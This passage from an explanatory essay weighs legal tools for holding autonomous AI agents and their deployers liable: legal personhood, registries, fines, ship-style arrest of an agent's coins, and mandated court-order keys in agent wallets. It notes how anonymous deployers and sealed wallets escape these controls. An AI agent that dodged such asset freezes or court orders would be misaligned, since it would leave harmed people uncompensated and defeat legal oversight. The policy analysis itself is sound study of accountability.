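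A larger bond would help, but nobody knows how large it should be for an agent that can change its business overnight. Courts could also disregard the agent's separate status when a deployer abuses that status, as they sometimes do with companies. Qu and colleagues conclude that full personhood risks encouraging people to shift harm onto their agents. They would hold people who materially enable or benefit from an agent liable along with it, especially if those people left out safeguards the law required, so Tomas would gain little from registering.

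Legal personality would also add less than it seems to. Tomas can already put his agent's money in a limited liability company, and Bayern's proposal for memberless companies would let software control one without new legislation. The hard cases are agents whose deployers want to stay hidden, and those deployers would not register them in any form. A registry might still help if cloud companies and exchanges agreed to serve only registered agents, but most of its effect would then come from those companies refusing service to the rest. The companies could instead demand the name of a responsible person, which would not require a new kind of legal person.

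Punishing the agent itself is also unlikely to work as it does for people. A fine deters a company because its managers and shareholders lose money. A fine would deter an agent only if the agent's goal made it avoid losses and it could connect the fine to what it had done. Courts can already order people to reprogram or delete a dangerous program, whatever its legal status.

### Obligations that follow the money

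Qu and colleagues prefer to attach enforceable obligations to an agent's assets. The law has long done something similar with ships. A foreign shipowner may be hard to sue, so a court can arrest the ship when it enters port and pay a creditor from its sale. The arrest usually brings the owner forward quickly to post security and get the ship released.

A court could treat an agent's coins the same way when they reach an exchange or are stablecoins. A deployer who wanted them back would have to come forward and prove a right to them. If nobody did, the court could use them to compensate victims. It wouldn't need to decide whether an agent can be guilty. A deployer found later would still be liable, though the seized money would reduce the debt.

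It fails for coins that never reach a company that could freeze them, such as bitcoin in a sealed wallet. A law could require agents' wallets to include a key for use under a court order, but thieves and corrupt officials could target that key, and people who deploy agents anonymously would leave it out. Regulated exchanges and cloud companies could then refuse payments from agents' wallets that lack the key, but they would first have to know which wallets belong to agents.
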